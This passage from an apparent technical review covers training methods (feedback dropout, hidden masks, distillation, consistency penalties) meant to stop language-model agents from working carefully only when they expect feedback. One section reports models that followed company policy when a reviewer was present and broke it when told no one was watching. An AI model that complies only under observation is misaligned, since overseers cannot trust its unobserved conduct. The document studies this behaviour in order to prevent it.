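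Concealment can be imperfect as long as no cue lowers the chance that feedback is missing below the threshold. At a dropout rate of p = 0.3, a phrase can be up to 1.6 times as common in prompts with feedback as in prompts without it before quick drafting becomes the better strategy. At p = 0.5, the limit is 3.75 times. A higher dropout rate therefore leaves more room for leaks the developer has overlooked.

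No one seems to have published an experiment that trains one policy with an announced mask and another with a hidden mask, then compares their first drafts. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained their travel-planning agents with something like a hidden mask, but tested them only with working tools. The evidence on concealment comes mostly from other kinds of training.

### Disguised blanks in masked language models

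Masked language modelling trains a network to fill in missing words. In *BERT* (2018), the training software selects 15% of the tokens in a text for the network to predict and replaces most of them with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a blank. (This symbol is part of the text, unlike the mask in feedback dropout, which is a random variable.) The mask token never appears when people use the trained network on ordinary text, so a network that worked well only around mask tokens would be of little use.

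The designers therefore disguised some of the blanks. They replaced 80% of the targets with the mask token, replaced 10% with a random word, and left the last 10% unchanged. In their example of a random replacement, "my dog is hairy" could become "my dog is apple". The input doesn't show which of the visible words the network will have to predict, so the network has to keep a useful representation of all of them.

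This only partly conceals the targets. Mask tokens make up 12% of the text, and every one is a target. Disguised targets make up another 3%, so a token that looks like an ordinary word is a target about 3.4% of the time (3 out of 88). The researchers compared this mixture with five others.

| Mask token | Random word | Unchanged | Name recognition, frozen network | Name recognition, fine-tuned | Sentence inference, fine-tuned |
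|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

The sentence-inference task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the frozen-network scores, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained a small new network that takes its activations as input.

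On one task, the 80/10/10 mixture scored 0.9 points higher than mask tokens alone with a frozen network, and 0.5 points higher after fine-tuning. It gained nothing on sentence inference. Disguising some blanks seems to have mattered most where no later training could correct the mismatch. The two mixtures that disguised every blank, using no mask tokens, scored lowest on sentence inference.

*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) later tested the 80/10/10 rule in models that had to predict a larger share of the text, about 40%. The rule did worse than using only mask tokens on most tasks. The exception was a test of sentiment in film reviews, where predicting unchanged words helped.

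Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, ran 5 million tokens of text through RoBERTa, a model trained to predict masked tokens, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. For each layer, they counted how many directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation in its activations. The intact text needed fewer directions in almost every layer, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. The network had reserved part of its capacity for mask tokens and did not use that part when there were none.

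Meng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. All mask tokens enter the network with the same representation, apart from their position. By the last layer, they must support predictions of many different words, so their activations must spread out in many directions. The researchers prove that these directions cannot all lie among those that real words use. If they did, repeated attention steps would collapse the activations towards a single direction. The proof covers only the network's attention steps.

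They think the 80/10/10 rule does not solve the problem, because ordinary words still get too little direct training. They tried two remedies. The first replaced every blank with a random word, which avoided the reserved dimensions but filled the context with wrong words. It scored 85.1 on average across eight language tasks, compared with 85.2 for ordinary masking. The second left the blanks out of the main network and used a small second network, later discarded, to make the predictions. It scored 86.1.

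For feedback dropout, this suggests that when feedback is off, a developer should remove the heading and the empty slot instead of filling the slot with something random. The comparison is loose, though. Mask tokens need so much capacity because a masked language model has to make a prediction at each one, whereas a policy does not have to predict anything at the tokens of a notice that feedback is unavailable.

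Even so, a placeholder may not be neutral. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write by filling in a row of mask tokens. The models had to infer a rule from examples, such as "choose the adjective", and the answer took up only the first mask token. Extra mask tokens after it should have made no difference, but the accuracy of LLaDA, which was trained this way from the start, fell steadily as their number grew. Dream, which its developers adapted from an ordinary language model, lost 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 extra mask tokens.

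### Removing the cue from a policy that already has a gate

A developer may discover a gate only after training and try to disable it by changing or removing the cue. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to follow a company policy mainly when a reviewer was present. In training, the models could read about the reviewer in a particular file. The researchers then presented the same facts in seven forms: the original file, the same file with its fields renamed, a file in a different place, a log, a note in plain English, a block of data in the system prompt, and a single sentence in the system prompt. In an eighth condition, they gave no sign of whether a reviewer was present.

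The table shows compliance rates for three trained models. The ranges cover the seven forms, and the last column gives two samples from the condition with no cue.

| Model and environment | Reviewer present | No reviewer | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, typecheck | 97–100% | 3–14% | 54%, 57% |
| Kimi K2.6, sales | 88–100% | 0–1% | 57%, 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, sales | 100% | 1–17% | 99%, 100% |

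Changing the form of the cue barely affected the gate. It still worked when the cue appeared in the system prompt, where the models had never seen it in training. When the cue was in an unfamiliar file, the models opened that file in at least 99% of episodes. So rewording or moving a cue does not hide it from a model that responds to its meaning and looks for it.

With no cue, the two base models behaved differently. The researchers describe the learned policy as relaxing only when told that nobody is watching. This description fits Qwen3.8, which complied almost every time unless it read that there was no reviewer, better than it fits Kimi, which broke the rule in more than 40% of episodes without any such assurance. Kimi's violations may be partly due to the researchers also removing the section on reviews from the company's policy document in the no-cue condition, which gave the models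 less reason to expect consequences.

These results suggest that a gated policy falls back on some default behaviour when the cue is hidden after training, and that this default may be hard to predict from how the policy behaves with the cue present. For example, Kimi and Qwen3.8 behaved almost the same way in the sales environment when the cue was present, but differed once it was removed.

Monitoring and feedback also differ in whether the developer can remove the cue. These models relaxed when told that no reviewer was present, and a developer can leave that statement out. A policy that gates on feedback relaxes when its prompt lists the test tool, but it needs that line to use the tool. A hidden mask keeps the line and makes it a less reliable sign that feedback will come.

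### Placebo and shuffled feedback as a training device

When feedback is off, the training software could send a message that looks like feedback instead of nothing. This could be placebo feedback, which has the usual heading but no useful content, or shuffled feedback, which is a real message from a different episode. Either would remove some of the structural cues discussed earlier, such as blank slots and shorter contexts.

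Placebo and shuffled messages are not needed to protect the first draft. If the mask is independent of everything in the policy's input so far, the policy cannot predict it, and an honest notice given after the draft works as well as a disguised one. Placebo and shuffled messages can affect only what the policy does next, when it would usually help the policy to have information about whether the message is reliable.

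A placebo hides very little at that point, because the policy can detect that it contains no test results. Detailed shuffled feedback is also easy to recognise. A policy that has written a median function will probably detect the mismatch if the error report is about sorting dates. If the report is about the right function, the policy can check it by working through the input given in the report.

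A bare verdict is easier to forge. Suppose that 40% of drafts are faulty, that a real test always gives the correct verdict, and that a forged verdict is "fail" 40% of the time regardless of the code. If the policy cannot judge its own draft, it has no way to tell the two apart. With a share p of forged verdicts,

P(faulty | "fail") = 1 − 0.6p

P(faulty | "pass") = 0.4p

At p = 0.3, 18% of "fail" verdicts are false alarms and 12% of "pass" verdicts are given to faulty code. The policy should learn to double-check after a pass and to hesitate before rewriting after a fail. This caution is sensible in training, but much of it is unnecessary if every verdict is real once the model is in use. Forged messages hide the withholding only if the policy cannot recognise them, and in that case they also teach it to distrust real ones.

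Learning this distrust also helps a policy if forgeries are common. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents given misleading evidence through their usual tool with agents given no evidence. Agents that did better with a reliable tool could do worse with a persistently misleading one than with no evidence.

The most encouraging results come from retrieval, where a model reads passages from a search engine before it answers. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. The table shows the resulting model's average lead over Llama-2-13B fine-tuned in two other ways.

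| Passage in the test | Lead over training without passages (points) | Lead over training with top results only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Training on irrelevant passages helped the model cope with them without reducing its ability to use good ones, probably because it learned to recognise when a passage was irrelevant. After training that also included some wrong passages, the model in *RA-DIT* (2023) tended to answer "I don't know" when the passage was wrong. Its behaviour depended on whether the retrieved text was useful, even though the passage always appeared under the same heading.

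False information that looks plausible is harder to train against. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* describes efforts to train three models with search results that the researchers had altered to support a wrong answer. One method trained the models to imitate successful attempts, including some that resisted the false results. Another used GRPO to reward correct answers, whether or not the search results were right.

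| Model | Training | Correct answers with true results | Adoption of false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | none | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | imitation | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | 92.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | imitation | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 94.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | none | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | imitation | 91.9% | 71.6% |
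| Gemma-4-31B | GRPO | 95.5% | 68.1% |

GRPO did little to make the models distrust true results, but it also did little to make them resist false ones. Imitation made all three models less accurate when they received true results, and two of them adopted false results more often than before. The false results were deliberately misleading, which made them a harder test than randomly shuffled messages would be.

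Changing the prompt made distrust more apparent. Telling six models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption to 70.0% with no loss of accuracy. The second instruction gives a model a way to check a suspect result, and a training environment could do the same by letting the policy rerun a test.

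The same work suggests that forged messages may be detectable inside the network. In the arithmetic tasks, the researchers multiplied or divided the numbers that a code tool returned, and flipped the sign of half of them. A probe on the activations after the first result separated true from false numbers almost perfectly in all three models, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. Two Qwen models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they went on to give the false number. The forgeries were not concealed from the models but still misled them. Many of the errors were large, however, and subtler ones might be harder to detect.

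A placebo can also have its own effects. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. In a control condition, the transcript showed a different call failing, which removed most of the effect. The models were apparently copying the call because it was in their context, even though it was marked as a failure. Shuffled feedback that quotes another attempt's code could cause the same copying, which would then partly influence the scores used in training.

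A developer who uses placebo or shuffled feedback despite these problems should check how the policy treats real feedback afterwards. *When Tools Lie* (2026) provides a suitable measure, the false-distrust rate, the share of correct tool outputs that an agent flags as wrong. An increase in this rate after training would show that the disguised feedback had taught the policy to distrust its tools. The original study used 31 problems per condition, so a single false alarm changes the rate by about three percentage points. A developer would need many more problems to detect a small increase.

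### When feedback disappears for good

A hidden mask works because the policy's input gives no advance sign that feedback will be missing. That may change after deployment. A company might shut down its test server and either delete the tool from every prompt or leave it there and let every call fail.

Hidden-mask training may never include prompts that don't list the tool. To keep the mask hidden, the developer has to list the tool in every training prompt, or at least in every prompt of the kind where feedback can fail. The policy therefore learns to draft carefully when the tool is listed, but training doesn't determine what it does when the tool isn't listed. It will probably still draft carefully, since training gave it no separate habit to switch to. However, the results with no monitoring cue show that two models can respond differently to a missing cue.

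If the tool stays in the prompt and never works, the first draft should still be careful, because the prompt looks the same as in training. The risk comes later in a session with many tasks, when the context contains a history of nothing but failed calls, which short training episodes would not include. A policy trained with a new mask for each call has also learned that one call's failure doesn't predict the next, so it may keep calling a tool that has stopped working.

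Animals rewarded on only some trials keep responding for longer after rewards end than those rewarded every time. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives a common explanation: occasional omissions make the end of rewards harder to distinguish from training. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, attribute the persistence to what animals learn on unrewarded trials rather than to the lower rate of reward. If unpredictability were essential, omissions that the animal could foresee should produce less persistence. *The effect of patterning of reinforcement on resistance to extinction* tested this with 40 rats rewarded for half of their bar presses, either at random or in a regular alternation that they could in principle use to predict the next omission. The groups did not differ significantly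 after rewards stopped. The rats may not have learned the longer patterns, and persistence is not the same as care, so the comparison offers only weak support for hiding the mask.

A hidden mask has another disadvantage when feedback disappears for good. It trains the policy to write the draft that scores best on average, which may not be the best draft when there is no feedback. Suppose the policy could also write an exhaustive draft that passes 96% of the tests with or without feedback, at a penalty of 0.30, for a net score of 0.66. At p = 0.3, the careful draft is better on average, with 0.740. If feedback is certain to be missing, the careful draft scores 0.60 and the exhaustive draft still scores 0.66, but training only with a hidden mask would not have favoured the exhaustive draft.

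One answer is to combine hidden and announced withholding. For example, out of every 100 training episodes, 20 might not list the test tool. The other 80 would list it, but it would fail in 24 of them, chosen at random after the first draft. The policy could then learn to write exhaustive drafts when the tool is not listed. When the tool is listed, it would fail 30% of the time, which is above the threshold, so careful drafts would still earn more reward than quick ones.

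That policy would still prepare differently depending on the tool line, so it would not be fully robust. But if the tool broke, the policy would still have a careful draft and score 0.60, while the fully gated policy would score 0.30. This protection depends on how often feedback fails in episodes whose prompts promise it. If the developer had kept the tool working in all 80 of those episodes and left it out of the other 20, the policy would have had plenty of practice without feedback but no reason to draft carefully when the tool was listed.

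## Training methods that tie behaviour with and without feedback together

When the mask is hidden, the score determines how carefully the policy drafts. Other training methods change how the policy learns from feedback, or keep it from reading the feedback at all. Their developers mostly wanted models that perform better without help and did not test for gating, so the methods' effect on a gate has to be inferred from what the policy reads in training.

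### Training the model to give the improved answer unaided

During training, feedback can help a model find a better answer, which the model then learns from a prompt that leaves the feedback out. *SafeBranch* did this by deleting the critic's advice from its training prompts. On-policy distillation is another way to do this. A student model writes a response, a teacher model assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

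*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that teachers guide students poorly once the student has made a mistake. The researchers took wrong solutions to mathematics problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of a wrong solution. In half of those late failures, it reached the same wrong answer as the student. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in these solutions, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real.

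Their method, CriticOPD, uses this ability to recognise errors:

1. The student attempts a problem. If the answer is right, ordinary on-policy distillation follows.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the solution and the reference answer, and lists the faulty paragraphs with a short fix for each.
3. The software keeps the student's text up to the end of the last faulty paragraph. The student reads the critique and continues from there.
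4. The teacher scores the new text with the critique in its context. The student learns from the same text with the critique removed.

The loss for the new text is

L = Σₜ KL( π_S(· | hₜ) ‖ π_T(· | hₜ, c) )

where π_S is the student, π_T is the teacher, hₜ is the problem and the text so far, and c is the critique. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only if they are identical. In practice, each token gets a credit of ln π_T(yₜ | hₜ, c) − ln π_S(yₜ | hₜ). If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the credit is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the token becomes more likely.

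In tests without a critique, a student model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 54.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation. A smaller student improved from 34.8% to 38.9%. When the feedback contained the reference answer but no critique, the larger student scored 48.7%, probably because it learned to state answers without deriving them.

The benefit came mainly from recovering after mistakes, and catching mistakes while writing is part of producing a careful first draft. On new problems, the CriticOPD student did about as well as the ordinary student when both started from scratch, but it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often when both continued from partial solutions that contained errors.

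CriticOPD updates the student only on prompts without a critique, so these updates cannot reward it for behaving differently when a critique is present, and they also don't train it to use one. The method needs reference answers, and its updates are only approximate because the student generated the new text with help that the loss leaves out.

### Training drafts and revisions in one group

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained DITTO, an eight-billion-parameter model, to imitate people in tasks such as haggling over a price. They trained it on responses written with and without feedback. DITTO first writes a draft, and a judge model returns a score and written comments. DITTO then reads the prompt again with the comments added and writes a second response, which also gets a score.

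GRPO compares all the drafts and revisions for a prompt in one group, so revisions that improve on their drafts tend to get positive credit. The update uses the probability of each response given the plain prompt. It therefore makes the revised response more likely when there are no comments. The full loss is

L = L_group + L_fb

where L_fb applies GRPO to the revisions alone, so that the model also gets better at using comments.

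When tested without comments, the model averaged 0.533 on ten tasks before training, 0.678 after ordinary GRPO and 0.726 after the combined method. On a negotiation task, the gap between revisions and drafts widened during training. Sun and colleagues consider a large gap useful because the model can learn from the revisions to write better drafts. Like other gaps between work with and without feedback, it isn't evidence that the model detects feedback and switches its behaviour accordingly.

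The method gives the policy a presence cue, because the comments are in its context when it writes the revision. But the draft's prompt contains no sign of them, and the draft is scored separately. Separate scoring could remove the incentive for a gate even if the prompt did list a tool. In the drafting example, a quick draft gains 0.08 when feedback is on, because the score comes after the repair. Scored before any repair, a quick draft gets 0.30 and a careful one gets 0.60, whether or not feedback follows, but the 0.08 gain is lost.

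### When the better-informed model is a bad example

Distillation can fail if the teacher's behaviour depends on information the student cannot infer. Suppose a test log shows whether a crash comes from function A or function B, and nothing else in the prompt does. A teacher that reads the log always edits the right function, but a student that copies it without the log edits each function half the time. The student would do better to inspect both functions, but the teacher never needs to, so the student has no example to copy.

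*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem can persist even with unlimited data. In its counterexample, which has one decision, two hidden states and two actions, the student can lose close to a quarter of the maximum reward. The paper also proves that distillation works efficiently if the student can always determine the hidden state from what it has observed. *SafeBranch* applied a similar rule by discarding examples that depended on facts found only in the advice.

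Giving the teacher more information does not reliably help. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that extra context can widen the difference between teacher and student without making the training signal more useful. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that the same reference solutions can help or hurt, depending on which of its own responses the student trains on.

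### Choosing help that the model can later do without

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to write hints that teach another model, the solver, skills it can use without the hints. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer reads one failed attempt and the reference solution, then proposes four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each usable hint, and the eight made with the best hint replace the failed attempts in training.

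To judge a hint, the researchers measure how much the successful attempts depend on it. For an attempt τ at question q with hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ = ln π(τ | q, h) − ln π(τ | q)

If p_h is the success rate with the hint, p is the success rate without it, and ρ_c is the average reliance of the correct attempts, then

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ_c)

Suppose hint A raises the success rate to 50% and makes every correct solution twice as likely as without the hint. Its reliance is ln 2, or 0.69, so the success rate without the hint is at least 0.50 / 2 = 25%. On another problem, hint B raises the success rate to 80% but makes every correct solution 20 times as likely. Its reliance is ln 20, or 3.0, so the success rate without the hint is only guaranteed to be at least 0.80 / 20 = 4%. Hint B produces more correct answers in training, but the model would rarely write them without the hint.

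The hint writer's reward combines both considerations:

R = [1 − p_h^G − (1 − p_h)^G] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / T)

The first factor is the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. The second factor shrinks as reliance grows, and T controls how quickly. Here ρ̂ is the reliance per token, averaged over the correct attempts.

The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks without hints.

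| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Learned hints, reliance ignored | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Learned hints, reliance penalised | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The penalty also changed the hints. On one geometry problem, the hint writer trained with the penalty wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the model introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The version trained without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations.

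Measuring reliance per token weakens the guarantee, which applies to the whole solution. A reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and the guaranteed success rate without the hint is then less than 1% of the rate with it. A hint could also give away a short final answer without changing the probability of most of the solution's tokens. One published hint written under the penalty mentions "a result just above 25" for a problem whose answer is 25. Training steps also take 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as in ordinary GRPO.

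The model has the hint in its context during these updates, so it can tell that a hint is present. The reliance penalty does not stop it from learning to behave differently when it sees one. The penalty favours hints for which the correct solutions with and without help are already similar. A developer could train a critic model in the same way, but not a test suite, because its output is fixed. The penalty might also discourage the critic from pointing out a specific error, which is often what makes feedback useful.

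### Penalising the difference between the two conditions

A more direct remedy adds a penalty for drafting differently when the tool is listed. Training would maximise

J(π) − β · KL( π(d | tool listed) ‖ π(d | tool not listed) )

where d is the first draft and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a policy writes quick drafts 90% of the time when the tool is listed and 10% of the time when it isn't, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. In the drafting example with p = 0.3, any β above about 0.063 makes careful drafting in every episode the best policy.

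The penalty rewards consistent behaviour, whether or not it is careful. At p = 0.1, a strong penalty would lead to quick drafts in both conditions, because quick drafts score better on average. A developer could prevent this by treating the drafts written without the tool line as a fixed target, so that training changes only the drafts written with it.

The penalty must also apply only to the first draft. After an error report arrives, a good policy repairs its code, but without a report it may have nothing to repair. Penalising this difference would favour a policy that ignored the report.

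Experiments on misleading hints show how consistency training can go wrong. A user's remark such as "I believe the answer is B" can cause a language model to change a correct answer. Consistency training tries to prevent this by teaching the model to answer the same way with and without the remark. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions, which match the model's output tokens, internal activations, attention patterns or how often it gives the suggested answer. They trained two models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, and about 80% of the suggestions were wrong.

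All four versions made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced how often the models followed correct ones by about as much. On questions that the models got wrong unaided, they had originally followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Depending on the version and model, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy each of these objectives by ignoring the suggestion.

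They also tried training one version on targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right. This mostly weakened the whole effect without making it selective. They suggest that rewarding correct answers might work better, and cite a method that does so with suggestions that are right half the time. The corresponding approach for feedback would be to match only the first drafts and reward good use of error reports through the final score.

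How well the training worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. During training, it was always at the start of the prompt. When the researchers moved it to the end, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. A penalty trained with the tool line in one place might similarly fail when another application lists its tools elsewhere. Varying the suggestion's position during training helped when the suggestion was at the end of the prompt, but in the Llama model it halved the benefit when the suggestion was at the start.

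The training also did not remove the mechanism behind the fault. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they have when there is no suggestion corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did before training. A policy trained to stop switching its behaviour according to feedback might likewise keep the mechanism for doing so.

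A softer version of the penalty allows useful differences in behaviour. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains one set of weights with and without extra information. The informed policy earns reward for solving the task but is penalised for diverging from the uninformed policy, which learns from the informed policy's solutions. The informed policy can still use its information when the reward outweighs the penalty, but a policy that switches behaviour when it detects feedback could also persist if switching earns enough reward.

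### Giving the extra information only to the value estimator

Reinforcement learning often uses a value estimator, such as the critic network in CARL, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. In asymmetric actor-critic methods, the estimator gets information that the policy doesn't, such as the reference solution. The developer discards the estimator after training.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, train the estimator V to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the final score R:

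L_V = Σₜ ( V(hₜ, z) − R )²

where hₜ is what the policy has read and written so far and z is the extra information. The credit for the next token is R − V(hₜ, z).

In the median task, suppose the estimator has the correct solution and predicts 0.9 until the policy writes the line that returns the middle element. It then lowers its prediction to 0.6, which matches the final score. The tokens of the faulty line start with a credit of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and those after it get 0. If the estimator had kept predicting 0.9, it would also have penalised the harmless lines that followed.

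The extra information makes the policy's updates less noisy, and it doesn't change their average direction as long as it doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. A reference solution meets this condition, but the result of running tests on the finished code does not, so the estimator cannot use the feedback most closely tied to the attempt. Cai and colleagues warn that an estimator that uses the hidden information but not the policy's own history gives biased updates, and that even the unbiased basic method can need an impractical number of episodes on some problems.

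In four experiments with a four-billion-parameter model, Venkatraman and colleagues got the highest training scores when the estimator had extra information. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the estimator could see the solved grid. They report scores on training tasks, not on a separate test.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested on new problems from a mathematics competition. With about 40,000 training problems, giving the estimator the reference answers sped up learning and improved the competition results. With only 1,460, the competition score rose faster but peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. On open-ended tasks, giving the estimator the grading criteria improved its predictions but not the policy.

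This method adds no presence cue because the policy's context is the same with or without the extra information. It could help with the undertrained mode in feedback dropout by crediting the right steps in episodes without feedback. But it cannot help much on tasks that the policy never solves unaided, since there would be no successes to credit. It also does not address a gate that the policy learns from other episodes whose prompts list a tool.

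### Varying how feedback fails

If feedback always fails in the same way during training, the policy may learn a response to that one failure. In the travel-planning experiment, Wu and colleagues used a single error message in which only the tool's name varied. A developer could instead mix timeouts, server faults, malformed results and empty messages.

*AgentRobustBench* provides indirect evidence for this approach. Zhou and colleagues trained with the standard GRPO loss on their randomly altered prompts, which contained no runtime errors. The table compares the resulting three-billion-parameter model with one trained the same way on clean data, over 1,194 tests in which the first tool call failed.

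| | Clean training data | Randomised training data |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 808 | 702 |
| Failures with no further tool call | 380 (47.0%) | 240 (34.2%) |
| Failures with a wrong tool call | 428 (53.0%) | 462 (65.8%) |

The second model gave up less often. It had 140 fewer failures in which it made no tool call, but 34 more in which it made a wrong one, so some of the extra persistence was wasted. The benchmark rewards calling the tool again, which is the right response to a brief fault. If a test server has shut down, the policy needs to check its own work instead.

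Other methods train on failures directly. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts seven kinds of tool failure into recorded runs, uses GPT-5 to write recovery steps, and trains a model on the repaired runs. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) restarts an attempt from the point where an error occurred and samples several continuations, so that GRPO can compare different ways of recovering from the same error.

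A gated policy could learn from such training to check a quick draft after the test tool fails. Its first draft might not improve, because the continuations start after the policy has written it. Varying the type of failure also does not change the incentive to write quick drafts, which depends on how often the tool fails, not on the error message.

### Which methods give the policy a presence cue

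| Method | Does the policy learn with a presence cue in its context? | Effect on the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| CriticOPD | No | Learns to correct mistakes unaided |
| DITTO | Only in revisions | Scored separately, before any comments |
| Learned hints | Yes, the hint | Written with the hint in view |
| Penalty on differences | Yes | Made similar in both conditions |
| Informed value estimator | No | More precise credit for each step |
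| Varied failures | Yes, the tool list | Careful only if failures are common enough |

A policy trained without a presence cue cannot have learned a gate from that training, but it may still respond to a cue after deployment. Paturi and colleagues found that just listing an irrelevant tool can change a model's answers. An agent that has to run tests also needs practice with a test tool, so its training must include some presence cue. Its developer could first use CriticOPD or an informed value estimator to improve unaided work, and then train with the tool listed. In that second stage, the developer would score each first draft before the tool becomes available and draw the mask only afterwards.
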